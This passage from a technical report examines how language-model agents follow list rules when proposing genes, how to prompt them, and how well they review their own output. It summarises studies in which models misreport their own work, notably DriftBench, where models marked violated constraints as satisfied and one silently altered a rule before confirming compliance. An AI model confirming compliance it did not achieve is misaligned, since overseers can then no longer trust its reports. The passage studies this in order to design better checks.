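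With eight rules, the models followed an individual rule about 41% of the time and all eight 5.7% of the time. The average pass rate for a single rule was close to $72\% \times 0.922^{k-1}$, where $k$ is the number of rules, so each added rule reduced the pass rate by about 8% relative to its previous value. Failures on different rules were nearly independent, so small failure rates compound, and no combination of rules avoids the loss. The strongest model, GPT-5.5, fell below a 50% chance of following every rule at seven rules, and 12 of the 15 models did so at three or fewer.

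The loss depended on the kind of rule. Models avoided a single forbidden word 98% of the time when that was the only rule, and still 87% of the time with eight or more. They obeyed a ban on using any word twice only 47% of the time when it was the only rule, and 28% on average. They produced an exact number of sentences every time when nothing else was asked, but only 54% of the time on average. By analogy, models might follow the exclusion rule in a crowded prompt more reliably than the rules on duplicates and length. The analogy is loose, since avoiding repeated words in an essay is harder than avoiding repeated names in a list. More importantly, the study varied the number of rules but never the length of one list, so it didn't test how models handle an instruction like "Avoid these 500 genes", which counts as one rule but gives the model 500 chances to break it.

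The study also included tasks with contradictory rules, to see which ones models would break. Models usually followed a ban on digits over a rule requiring numbers, but they followed a rule requiring certain words over a ban on a letter in those words. This is another reason to doubt that prohibitions are weaker in general. The results also suggest a risk for exclusion lists, because a prompt that requires exactly 100 genes forces the model to break a rule if it runs out of new ones at 80. The prompt should specify which rule to break in that case.

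Most attempts to improve compliance through the prompt did little. The order of the rules had little effect, and asking three models to plan first did not consistently help. Having the model check and revise its answer added 0 to 11.5 percentage points to the share of fully correct replies. Allowing five attempts instead of one added at most 22 to 24 points, less than half of what independent attempts would have added, because models tended to fail in the same way each time.

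### Writing the prompt

The best-supported advice is to name the tested items, state that they have been tested, and prohibit them, all immediately before the request for a new batch. For a gene screen, the harness could insert text like this, followed by the list: "The laboratory has already tested the following genes, so a repeat adds nothing. Do not propose any of them." The evidence for this form comes from edits to a phone agent, but the form takes little work to adopt.

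In every round, the harness should generate the exclusion list from its full record, not just from recent attempts, and use the same name for each gene throughout the prompt.

A model needs some detailed results to choose well, but the failed-task examples made two of the three phone-agent models repeat themselves more. More detail may not help, so it is worth testing whether a shorter history reduces the repeats.

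If the catalogue is small, the harness can leave tested items off the list of options it gives the model. Chen and colleagues kept rejected edits on the list because their experiment required it, but anyone who only wants new proposals can leave them out. This works less well with a large library, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 often named genes outside the library even when its prompt listed every untested gene.

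The prompt should also say that a shorter list is better than one with repeats, so that the model can return fewer items when it runs out of valid ones. It should ask for the final list in a marked block. In an early audit of the many-rules study, models often obeyed a rule and then broke it in a note about having obeyed it, for example by naming the letter they had avoided. Similarly, if a gene agent writes "I left out EXOSC1", a harness that collects every gene name in the reply could count EXOSC1 as a proposed gene.

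Whoever writes the prompt should test it with sets of already-tested genes from the agent's own runs, because random genes are too easy to avoid, as the fixed test showed. They should also collect more than one reply per prompt. Even with their models at the least random setting, Chen and colleagues got three matching replies to the same prompt only 25–38% of the time.

Even the best wording doesn't guarantee a batch without repeats. Suppose it left each entry with a 3% chance of being a repeat, independently of the others. A batch of 100 would then contain three repeats on average, and only about one batch in twenty would have none. To get a clean batch 95% of the time, the rate per entry would have to be about 0.05%. The 3% comes from a different task and may be too high or too low for genes, but a prompt would have to be extraordinarily good to reach 0.05%. Chen and colleagues suggest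 a deterministic filter for loops that must never repeat an item, but they did not test one.

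## Asking the model to review its own list

No prompt reliably keeps every bad item out of a batch, so an obvious next step is to show the model its batch and ask whether any item breaks the rules. The wording of that request determines how much work the model must do to answer. Some requests let it answer with one word for a whole batch of 100 genes, while others require it to write something about each gene.

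### Four ways to ask

The simplest review is a single question about the whole list:

> Here is your list. Is every item allowed, new and different from the others?

A model asked whether its list follows the rules can answer "yes" without checking any gene against them. Unless it writes out its reasoning first, the review consists only of that one-word answer, and a "no" would not identify which gene broke a rule.

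A checklist splits the question by rule:

> Answer yes or no. (1) Is every item in the allowed set? (2) Is every item absent from the tested set? (3) Does every item appear only once? (4) Are there exactly 100 items?

Asking about each of the four rules separately makes it harder for the model to overlook a rule altogether. But each answer still covers the whole list, and the model can answer "yes" to all four questions about as easily as to one, without checking every item.

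A table requires an entry for each item:

> Write one row per item. Copy the matching entry from the allowed set, then the matching entry from the tested set, then the number of any earlier row with the same item. If there is no match, write "none". Give your verdict last.

For the earlier example, with A to L allowed, B, E and H tested, and C, E, M, C proposed, a correct review would look like this:

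| Item | Match in allowed set | Match in tested set | Earlier row | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | C | none | none | valid |
| E | E | E | none | already tested |
| M | none | none | none | not allowed |
| C | C | none | 1 | duplicate |

The verdict comes last because a model writes from left to right. If it wrote the verdict first, it might fill in the other columns to match. The table is also the longest of these replies. For 100 genes it would probably take at least 1,500 tokens, which is more than the average reply from Wainrib and colleagues' simpler agents, even though those agents were told to check every gene.

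The fourth option is to start a fresh conversation:

> Below are an allowed set, a tested set and a list. Report every item on the list that breaks a rule, and name the rule.

The same model still does the judging, but the harness sends it only the two sets, the rules and the list, without its earlier arguments for choosing each gene. The harness can also prompt for a checklist or a table.

### Finding a match and finding none

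The membership and exclusion rules require opposite kinds of evidence:

| | Membership rule | Exclusion rule |
|---|---|---|
| Shows that an item is valid | one matching entry in the allowed set | no match anywhere in the tested set |
| Shows that an item breaks the rule | no match anywhere in the allowed set | one matching entry in the tested set |

This limits what a reader can learn from a completed table. The model has to quote a library entry to approve a gene under the membership rule, and a reader can look that entry up. But it approves a gene under the exclusion rule by writing "none", which it would also write if it had never looked. In BioDiscoveryAgent's fifth round, only 2.7% of randomly picked genes would have been repeats, so writing "none" for every gene in a random batch without checking would be correct about 97% of the time.

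If models are better at finding matches than at noticing gaps, their reviews should catch more repeated genes, which break the exclusion rule, than genes from outside the library, which break the membership rule. A repeated gene has a match for the model to find, while a gene from outside the library has none. Nobody seems to have tested this on batches, but existing benchmarks test whether models notice what is missing from a text.

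*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and records of code changes, then showed models the original and shortened versions and asked for the missing lines. In set terms, this is the same as a membership check, since both look for entries in one list that have no match in another. The scores below are F1 scores in percent, which combine the share of missing lines that the model named with the share of its named lines that were missing.

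| Model | Poems | Number sequences | Code changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.3 | 85.2 | 26.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.5 | 91.4 | 35.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 |

The number sequences look most like a gene list, with one short item per line, and the two reasoning models did well on them. But some sequences rose or fell in equal steps, so a model could spot a missing number from the pattern alone, and a gene list has no such pattern. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are out of date as a measure of what models can do.

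The same models are much better at finding text that is present. Mixtral-8x7B, an older open model, got a perfect score on a standard test of finding one sentence in a text of similar length, but only 14.7% on the omissions. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines instead of removing them, three models scored around 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code changes. They suggest that a model's attention mechanism works by matching against text that is present, so it has nothing to match when text is missing. Marking each gap with a placeholder raised scores by 35.7% on average.

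The insertion test probably exaggerates the contrast. The inserted lines came from Harry Potter, and a reader could spot them in a poem without seeing the original. An out-of-library gene such as MED18 looks just like the valid genes around it, so the omission scores are the better guide to membership checks.

Models in the benchmark did worse when fewer lines were missing, so they may also struggle to review a batch with only two or three bad genes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on poems fell from 78.8% to 66.1% when the instructions came after the two texts instead of before them, so it seems sensible to explain the review before showing the lists.

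A model can get even a direct question about one item wrong. *On the Brittleness of LLMs* (November 2025) found that otherwise capable models made mistakes on questions as simple as whether the set of four card suits contains "North". In preliminary experiments, the error rate rose with the size of the set, so mistakes may be more likely when a model checks a gene against a set of 500 tested genes.

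In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found the problem with absence in medicine too. They tested models that check AI-written clinical notes against a transcript of the consultation, measuring how often a judge scored a flawed note below an otherwise identical clean one (chance is 0.5). Across eight judge designs, the rate was 0.79–0.94 when the flaw was something added or altered, and 0.50–0.63 when it was an omission. Rewording the prompt, taking votes and optimising the prompt automatically did not produce usable detection of omissions.

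Detection improved when the model listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. A single prompt for both steps flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions, with a false-alarm rate of 6.2%. A pipeline that checked each fact separately flagged 24.6%, with a false-alarm rate of 2.7%. Both methods still missed most of these notes. Fox and colleagues attribute about a third of the improvement to having a list of facts and the rest to giving a separate verdict on each. A batch of genes is already a list, so a review needs only the separate verdicts, which is a reason to prefer the table to one overall question.

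A harness can also turn the exclusion rule into a search for a match. Let $R = A \setminus T$ be the allowed items that nobody has tested yet. Then

$$B \subseteq R \iff B \subseteq A \ \text{ and } \ B \cap T = \varnothing$$

so the model can approve a gene under both rules by quoting one entry from $R$. Every approval then includes something a reader can look up. The drawback is that a repeated gene now shows up only as a missing match, which is the kind of error models seem worse at noticing. $R$ may also contain thousands of names to search.

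### Is checking easier than producing?

The usual argument for self-review comes from computer science. For many problems, such as large sudokus, checking a solution seems much easier than finding one. So a model that often fails to produce a correct answer might still recognise that its answer is wrong.

In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025) dispute this. They argue that the formal difficulty of a problem should hardly matter to a model that works by something like approximate retrieval. They tested a version of GPT-4 from June 2023 on four tasks that a program can check exactly:

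- In Game of 24, the model combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24.
- In graph colouring, it colours the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour.
- In Blocksworld, it plans a sequence of moves to rearrange blocks.
- Mystery Blocksworld is the same planning task with the names disguised.

In one setup, GPT-4 proposed an answer, a separate query asked it to criticise that answer, and the harness added any criticism to the next prompt. This continued until GPT-4 approved an answer or the harness reached its limit of rounds. In another setup, a program that was always right took over the role of critic. The table shows the share of 100 problems that ended with a correct answer:

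| Task | One answer, no review | GPT-4 as critic | Program as critic, says only right or wrong | Same prompt up to 15 times, program picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 9% |

Self-critique made the results worse on three tasks and better on Blocksworld. The program's checks improved the results on all four. In the last column, GPT-4 got no feedback and answered the same prompt repeatedly until the program accepted an answer, yet it did about as well as when it was told that its earlier answers were wrong. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from having many attempts and a reliable way to tell when to stop.

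GPT-4 failed as a critic mostly by rejecting correct answers rather than accepting wrong ones. In graph colouring it rejected 93.5% of wrong answers, but also 113 of the 118 correct ones. In Mystery Blocksworld it rejected 100 of 103 correct plans. It rejected a much smaller share of correct answers on Game of 24 (21%) and ordinary Blocksworld (15%), the tasks on which self-critique did least harm or helped.

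Of the four tasks, graph colouring is the closest to a list check. A program checks each connection in turn by comparing the colours of the two points it joins. When GPT-4 criticised colourings, it cited connections that didn't exist and misstated the colours of points. A model reviewing a gene list could make a similar mistake by quoting an entry that isn't in the tested set.

In Game of 24, GPT-4 also rejected some expressions after evaluating them correctly. When given expressions that did equal 24, it computed the right value for 81.6% of them but accepted only 79.1%. A table review can have the same fault, with a correct row followed by a verdict that doesn't match it.

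For list rules, the argument that checking is easier has a more basic problem. It applies only to tasks that are hard to do and easy to check, but a list that obeys the four rules is easy to produce, since a program can take the first 100 names in $R$. Choosing promising genes is hard, but the review doesn't test whether they are promising. To follow the rules while writing, the model has to compare each new name with the allowed set, the tested set and the names it has already written. Reviewing the list requires the same comparisons. If the model skipped them the first time, it may skip them again, so a review helps only if it makes the model compare more carefully.

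Checking a batch of 100 genes against a tested set of 500 means comparing 50,000 pairs, and the duplicate rule adds 4,950 pairs within the batch. With a library of 8,000 names, the membership rule adds up to 800,000 more. A program can index the names so that each lookup takes roughly one step, and it will not miss a name it has stored.

A model can sometimes find a match without writing out all 50,000 comparisons, because its attention mechanism relates each token to all the earlier ones. But the names of genes in the same family share most of their letters, so the model may confuse them or miss one. The reply doesn't show whether the model compared every pair, and if it didn't, an "all clear" is partly a guess.

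### What reasoning changed

GPT-4 in 2023 was not trained to write long reasoning before it answered, as many current models are. *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, an August 2026 paper by Chen, Chen and colleagues, shows how much difference this can make on short lists. The researchers gave models 15 English words and a rule such as "contains a double letter". They either asked for all the words that satisfied the rule or asked about each word in a separate query. The scores are again F1, here on a scale from 0 to 1:

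| Model | Lists all matching words | Judges one word per query |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.1, reasoning off | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, reasoning off | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5.1, reasoning on | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, reasoning on | 0.96 | 1.00 |

The review prompt "report every item that breaks a rule" gives the model a listing task. Without reasoning, these models did worse at listing than at judging the same words one by one. With reasoning, even at a low setting, the difference nearly disappeared. The paper's explanation is that the model uses its reasoning to apply the rule to each word in turn, which the table form of review explicitly instructs it to do.

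The researchers also tried something close to that table, having the model mark every word as matching or not in a single reply. Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.40 when it listed the matching words, 0.53 when it marked every word, and 0.76 when each word had its own query. Two smaller models improved in the same order, though the marking format helped one only slightly. A table may therefore recover part of the benefit of separate queries for a model without reasoning. For 100 genes, separate queries would mean sending both lists to the model 100 times, which is slow and expensive compared with running a few lines of code.

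These results are encouraging for self-review, but checking a word for a double letter requires only the word itself, with no need to search a second list. The lists were also much shorter than a batch of 100 genes.

Wu and Yao make a broader case for checking in *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch* (2025). Their method gives the model a problem and a candidate answer, and tells it to check the candidate before working out its own answer. The candidate can be a random guess, and for mathematics problems they always used "1". With this kind of prompt, Gemini 3 Pro reached 94.9% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and made about 30% fewer errors than without it. In tests on models without built-in reasoning, the method made replies roughly 20–50% longer.

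A random guess contains almost no useful information, so the benefit must come from the checking. Wu and Yao argue that testing a wrong answer makes the model state conditions it might otherwise have missed. Their argument assumes that checking is easier than solving for models. One reason they give is that most people believe this about computation and that models' outputs match what most people believe, but this is weak evidence of what models can do. They also found that models answered better when the candidate answer was correct, but they acknowledge that a correct candidate gives the model extra information.

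A harness could use the method by showing the model a draft batch and asking it to check the draft before writing the final one. That might well produce a cleaner list. But Wu and Yao scored the final answer, not the model's verdict on the candidate answer, so their results don't show that the review was accurate. A model could call a bad draft valid and still write a better list afterwards. The method also turned some right answers into wrong ones, especially with small models.

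### Checks that stop too early

A reviewer can reject obvious errors and still miss less obvious ones. In *When Verification Fails*, Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked models whether scientific claims followed from clinical trial reports, tables or charts. False claims in existing benchmarks usually have one conspicuous error, such as a changed number. The researchers wrote claims in which the most conspicuous part was true and a less conspicuous part was false. They suspected that models check the conspicuous part and then stop.

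All eight commercial models accepted more of the new false claims than of the ordinary ones, on all three kinds of evidence. For charts, GPT-5.4's rejection rate fell from 92.5% to 87.7%, and Gemini 3.0 Flash's fell from 87.3% to 60.6%. The Claude models did fairly well, but they also rejected many true claims, so Liu and colleagues attribute the Claude results more to caution than to better checking.

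When a model reviews a list of genes, the most obvious check is whether each name belongs to a real gene that fits the problem. A model that checks only this will approve EXOSC1 even if the library doesn't contain it. This is only an analogy to the study, because finding the less prominent errors there usually required the model to combine several facts, while checking membership only requires a search.

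The researchers then told Gemini 3.0 Flash to accept a claim only if the evidence supported every part, and in one version it first had to list the parts. With these stricter instructions, it caught more of the new false claims but also rejected more true ones. Less strict instructions had the opposite effect. The wording changed how willing the model was to reject a claim, without making it much better at telling true claims from false ones. A rule-by-rule checklist has a similar structure, so a higher detection rate doesn't by itself show that the checklist helps, because the false-alarm rate may have risen too.

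The same study also tested self-review on a small scale. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, checked its own answers to 200 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, and 200 from GPQA Diamond. A stronger model judged the checks and counted a rejection as valid only if GPT-4o-mini had identified the actual mistake.

| Instruction | F1, AIME | F1, GPQA | Precision of rejections, AIME | Precision of rejections, GPQA |
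|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.238 | 0.165 | 0.226 | 0.206 |
| Ordinary | 0.287 | 0.218 | 0.256 | 0.253 |
| Strict | 0.347 | 0.262 | 0.290 | 0.273 |

Strict instructions helped on every measure, but the scores stayed low. These problems are much harder than looking up a gene, and a model that can't solve a problem may be unable to find the mistake in its own solution. The scoring method still applies to list reviews, because a simple yes-or-no score would count it as a success if a reviewer said that a batch was invalid but named the wrong gene.

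A harness can measure how confident the model is in a verdict instead of just asking for one. Phalod tested this in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026). A model chose an answer to a multiple-choice question and was then asked in a second prompt whether that answer was correct. The score was the probability the model gave to "True". Phalod compared this with a score from the first pass, based on the average probability of the tokens in the chosen answer. Both scores were evaluated by AUROC, the probability that a random correct answer gets a higher score than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

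| Model | Science questions, first pass → self-review | Common misconceptions, first pass → self-review |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.555 → 0.886 | 0.593 → 0.667 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | slight gain | 0.562 → 0.363 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | loss | 0.614 → 0.494 |

The science questions came from ARC-Challenge, and the misconceptions from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly. Self-review helped Qwen2.5-7B a great deal on the science questions. TinyLlama's score of 0.363 means it usually assigned more confidence to its wrong answers than to its right ones. The results on the two sets probably differ partly because a model that has learned a misconception will repeat it when it reviews its answer. If a model wrongly associates a gene with a particular library, it may likewise repeat the error when it reviews its list.

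The prompt's wording mattered here too. On the misconceptions, describing the task as an audit raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score from 0.548 to 0.620, compared with 0.611 on its first pass. Phalod also found that adding up the token probabilities instead of averaging them often gave a better score than self-review, without a second query. None of the models had more than 8 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about current commercial models. For a gene list, the scores could at most help decide which items to check first.

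### Does a fresh conversation help?

There is some evidence that a model reviews its answer better when it can't see the reasoning behind it. In their coding tests, Wu and Yao compared two kinds of second query. One showed the model its earlier answer and reasoning and asked it to improve them. The other showed only the answer and asked the model to check it first. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, Llama 3.1 8B solved 81.1% with one query, 85.9% when it saw its reasoning again and 90.2% when it saw only the answer. On MBPP, another such set, the figures were 56.8%, 56.2% and 61.5%. On simple function-calling tasks, the two kinds of second query did equally well. The prompts also differed in wording, so the missing reasoning may not explain the whole gap.

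*Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) reports that models approve more readily after seeing an earlier round of auditing and repair. The tests used open models with reasoning off. If this holds for gene lists, a harness that repeatedly reviews and corrects a batch in one conversation would get approvals more easily as it goes on, and the last "all valid" would be the least reliable. Starting a new conversation for each review avoids this and adds little overhead.

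A model reviewing its own list still has the habits that produced the list. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on questions about medical images. Each was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers, even after the researchers accounted for how lenient each model was and how easily other models accepted its errors. The researchers mention shared blind spots and a familiar answer style as possible reasons.

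The evidence from mathematics is less clear. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at rejecting wrong answers when the answers were its own. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's wrong answers, so those errors may simply have been hard to find. All three models more easily detected the errors made by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three.

A different model might catch errors that a fresh conversation with the same model would miss. The advantage could be smaller with exact rules, because a name is either on the list or not, and no persuasive argument can mislead the reviewer. A model that tended to propose genes from one family could still overlook members of that family when reviewing, but nobody has measured this.

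### The nearest test of list review

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to score a model's review of its own batch item by item against an explicit allowed set and tested set. The closest is a second part of *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, where Chen and colleagues planted errors in lists and asked a model to correct them.

GPT-5.1 received the 15 words, the letter rule and a proposed list of the words that satisfied the rule. Some lists were correct, some contained two words that broke the rule, and some lacked two words that should have been there. The model had to name the words to remove and to add. The test used 114 sets of words.

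| Edit | When the list needed it | When the list was already correct | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a word | 94% | 64% | 30 points (22 to 40) |
| Add a word | 64% | 54% | 9 points (−1 to 20) |

GPT-5.1 caught almost all of the planted words that broke the rule, but it also removed valid words from 64% of the correct lists.

The second row matters less for an agent's batch, because a batch of 100 genes doesn't have to include every valid gene. A reviewer only has to judge the genes on the list, not think of missing ones. That is the easier of the two tasks here, but the reviewer still raised many false alarms.

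The same pattern appeared in an earlier version of the test with synonyms, where the correct lists had only three to eight words. Qwen2.5-7B caught 71% of the planted wrong words, but it also removed an average of two words from each correct list. Synonyms missing from the reference dictionary can't explain these removals, because every word on a correct list came from the dictionary.

In neither test did the reviewer write the list itself. For that we have to turn to another experiment in the paper, apparently also on synonyms. Four Qwen2.5 models each produced ten lists per question. The researchers pooled the words and asked the same model about each one separately. The paper reports what share of the words was correct before and after this review, and how many of the correct words survived, which is enough for a rough estimate of both error rates. If $v$ is the share of correct words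 before the review, $\pi$ the share afterwards and $\kappa$ the fraction of correct words that survived, then the fraction of wrong words that survived is

$$\frac{\kappa v (1-\pi)}{\pi (1-v)}$$

For Qwen2.5-72B, $v$ is 0.045, $\pi$ is 0.094 and $\kappa$ is 0.90, which gives 0.41. The model therefore caught about 59% of its own wrong words and wrongly rejected about 10% of the correct ones. For the other three sizes, the detection rate is between 48% and 77%, and the false-alarm rate is between 10% and 56%. These estimates use averages over many questions. Gaps in the dictionary do affect these estimates, because some of the "wrong" words the models kept were probably real synonyms.

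The pool contained so many wrong words that the list was still poor after the review. For three of the four models, the reviewed list scored lower than a list written in one attempt, and for the fourth it scored about the same.

Whether a word counts as a synonym is also more a matter of judgement than whether a gene has been tested. A current reasoning model might do far better than these figures if it filled in a table with both lists in view, and the results with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 on letter rules give some reason to expect that. But we can't tell from those results how often such a model would miss one repeated gene among 500 tested ones.

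## False confirmation and how to measure it

Language models that write research proposals can copy out their instructions almost perfectly, break some of them in the proposal, and then mark every one as satisfied. Kruthof (2026) measured this in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* with DriftBench, a benchmark of 38 research briefs from 24 fields. Each brief sets a research question, five to eight hard constraints (such as a minimum sample size), and three to five "banned moves".

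Kruthof tested seven models and analysed 2,116 runs. In the "pressure" runs, the user asked for a proposal, then asked over four turns for more novelty, a stronger design, an extra component and a tighter causal story, and finally asked for a finished version. In other runs, the user stopped after one turn, replaced the four requests with "Continue.", or interrupted the requests twice to send the model back to the brief.

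After each of the first five turns, the program copied the conversation and, in the copy, asked the model to reproduce the brief's constraints and banned moves. Accuracy on the last of these tests was 97.3%, and most of the shortfall came from Gemini 3.1 Pro replies that had hit a length limit. The model could reproduce the rules while its proposal was breaking them. Because the brief was still in the prompt, this required only finding and copying the rules, not remembering them.

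A language-model judge then scored each final proposal from 0 to 4, where 4 means the proposal fully met every hard constraint. Kruthof's "knows-but-violates" rate is the share of pressure runs in which the model restated the rules with at least 80% accuracy but its proposal scored below 4. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, the rate was 7.9% for GPT-5.4, 75.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 93.4% for Llama 3.3 70B. Pressure worsened the results but did not cause every failure, since about a third of single-turn proposals also scored below 4.

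One brief, about measles outbreaks in US counties, excluded counties with fewer than 10,000 residents. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote 1,000 in its first proposal and kept that figure to the end. Its final checklist has the line "No counties with < 1000 residents: Yes", although it had written 10,000 one turn earlier, when the program prompted it to copy the rules. A checklist line can therefore be true as written but still be a false confirmation, because the model has changed the rule.

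### A checklist that never says no

The system prompt instructed the models to end every answer with a constraint checklist, so each final proposal included a self-review. For five commercial models, Kruthof compared these checklists with a judge's verdict on each constraint. In the pressure runs, with and without the reminders, the judge marked 282 of 4,658 constraints as stretched or violated, which Kruthof calls "departures".

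Of the 282 departures, 229 appeared in the model's final checklist. The model marked 223 of these as compliant, 27 of them with some hedging, and gave no verdict on the other six. Nearly all of the 53 departures missing from the checklists came from Sonnet 4.6 replies that a length limit had cut off. The system prompt told the models to refuse any request that would break a constraint and to say so, but they openly renegotiated a constraint in only two of the 282 cases.

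The models also flagged none of the 4,052 constraints in the checklists that the judge considered satisfied, so the detection rate was 0 out of 229 and the false-alarm rate was 0 out of 4,052. Because the models ticked every constraint, a tick gave no information about whether a constraint was satisfied. The checklists would still score about 95% on overall accuracy, because most constraints were satisfied.

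*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) reports a similar result for models judging whether reports were good enough. When asked for a free-form verdict, Claude Sonnet, Haiku and Opus passed every correct report, but they also passed most reports with a missed finding (Sonnet 100%, Haiku 83.3%, Opus 75.0%). The judges became far too strict when given a model-generated checklist, passing at most 4.2% of the correct reports, compared with at least 95.8% when a person had written the checklist.

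### How serious were the departures?

The judge labeled 268 of the 282 DriftBench departures "stretched" and only 14 "violated". Seven of the 14 appeared in a final checklist, and the models flagged none of them. The pattern therefore holds for clear violations, but there are very few of these cases.

Some of the 223 apparent false confirmations may have been correct. Kruthof had Opus 4.6 reread a sample of 50 departures without the earlier verdicts. It classified the proposal as breaking the constraint in 6 cases, as complying in 19 and as unclear in 25. The unclear proposals often claimed compliance without enough detail to check, such as marking a budget as met with no breakdown.

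The knows-but-violates rate also depends heavily on the judge. GPT-5.4 scored the same proposals 0.535 points lower on average than Opus 4.6 did. Most scores were 3 or 4, on either side of the cut-off, so the stricter scoring moved many runs below it. Switching the judge from Opus 4.6 to GPT-5.4 raised the rate from 7.9% to 42.1% for GPT-5.4's own proposals and from 25.0% to 80.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Both judges found about the same drop in compliance under pressure.

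GPT-5.4 may be too strict. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions as requirements when judging coding agents. But human raters also found more problems than the main judge did. Of the 486 constraints that both labelled, the humans marked 61 as stretched or violated, and the judge marked 26. The humans marked 27 as violated, and the judge marked none as violated.

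The raters read the proposals without the closing checklists that the judge saw. Kruthof suggests that the models' claims of compliance may explain part of the gap. If so, the false confirmations also misled the judge used to measure them.

Kruthof also wrote deterministic checks for 104 of the 234 constraints, mostly numeric limits. The checks agreed with the judge in 96.3% of the cases they could decide, but Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.16. When violations are rare, two checkers can agree on almost every item and still disagree about which items are wrong.

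### From research briefs to gene lists

The DriftBench rates are weak evidence of how often a model would approve a bad batch of genes. Whether a gene is in the tested set leaves no room for interpretation, and a model might be more willing to flag a clear breach. The DriftBench checklists also had one line per rule, whereas a table review requires a verdict on each gene.

The judges marked 2.5% of prohibitions as stretched or violated, the lowest rate among the eight kinds of constraint. The rate for resource limits was 19.8%, although the benchmark had only seven of them. This is mildly encouraging for the exclusion rule, which is also a prohibition. But the exclusion rule covers 500 genes, while a prohibition in a research brief usually rules out one or two things.

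A model that restates the exclusion rule correctly may still break it, so a harness should not treat the restatement as a check. A reviewer's "all valid" verdict should not count as evidence until someone has shown that the same reviewer rejects invalid items.

### How good the reviewer has to be

Suppose that each item in a batch of $k$ is invalid with probability $q$, and that the reviewer catches each invalid item with probability $d$. The harness removes whatever the reviewer flags, or replaces it with something valid. If the errors and the misses are all independent, the chance that no invalid item remains is

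$$P(\text{clean}) = \bigl(1 - q(1-d)\bigr)^k$$

For a batch of 100 in which 5% of items are invalid, this gives:

| Detection rate | Invalid items left, on average | Clean batches |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (no review) | 5 | 0.6% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 8% |
| 80% | 1 | 37% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 95% | 0.25 | 78% |
| 99% | 0.05 | 95% |
| 99.8% | 0.01 | 99% |

A reviewer that catches 80% of violations cuts the average number of wasted places per batch from five to one, but nearly two thirds of batches would still contain a bad item. Getting 99% of batches clean takes a detection rate of 99.8%. At the 9.1% rate of out-of-library names that Wainrib and colleagues measured for Sonnet 4.6, the 80% reviewer would leave only 16% of batches clean, and getting 99% clean would take a detection rate of about 99.9%.

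Real errors are not independent. Sonnet 4.5's out-of-library names built up over the rounds, so its first batches would have been clean without a review, while almost all its later ones would have needed a near-perfect review. Misses can cluster too. If a reviewer finds every violation in 80% of batches and approves the other 20% without checking them, its detection rate is still 80%, but about 80% of batches end up clean rather than 37%. A test should therefore record both how many violations the reviewer catches and how many lists end up clean.

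A model that reviews the same list repeatedly will probably miss many of the same violations each time, and different models also share errors. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of automatic verifiers, nine leading judge models together amount to only about two independent votes. If each review detects 80% of violations, four independent reviews would miss only 0.16% and meet the 99% target, but two would detect only 96%.

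False alarms add up in the same way. If the reviewer wrongly flags 1% of valid items, 63% of fully valid batches of 100 will get at least one false alarm. This does little harm if the harness replaces the flagged gene with another good one. It matters more if the harness requests a new list until the reviewer approves every item, because the reviewer will reject most of the valid lists.

### Planting violations

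The direct way to measure a reviewer is to give it lists with known violations. The tester starts with lists that code has confirmed to be valid and changes some of the entries:

| Planted error | Rule it breaks |
|---|---|
| A real gene outside the library, from the same family as genes on the list | Membership |
| An invented name that looks like a gene | Membership |
| A gene from the tested set | Exclusion |
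| An old alias of a tested gene | Exclusion |
| A second copy of a gene higher up the list | Duplicates |
| One entry too many or too few | Length |

The alias belongs in the test only if the reviewer can see which names are equivalent. Otherwise a miss would reflect a lack of information rather than careless checking.

Tests that plant errors commonly count a real mistake as a false alarm if nobody planted it. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) planted five errors in each of 30 documents, had models review them, and scored the reviews this way. It also had to match the reviewers' descriptions to the planted errors by line number and keywords. Rules for a gene list avoid both problems because code finds every violation, planted or not, and the reviewer only has to name the gene.

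The tester should vary the length of the lists, say 20, 50 and 100 genes, and the size of the tested set, because *On the Brittleness of LLMs* found more errors with larger sets. The tester should also vary where the planted gene appears in the list and where its match appears in the tested set, in case the reviewer reads the beginning more carefully than the middle. Some lists should have only one violation. If every list has five, the tester can't tell whether the reviewer would notice one on its own.

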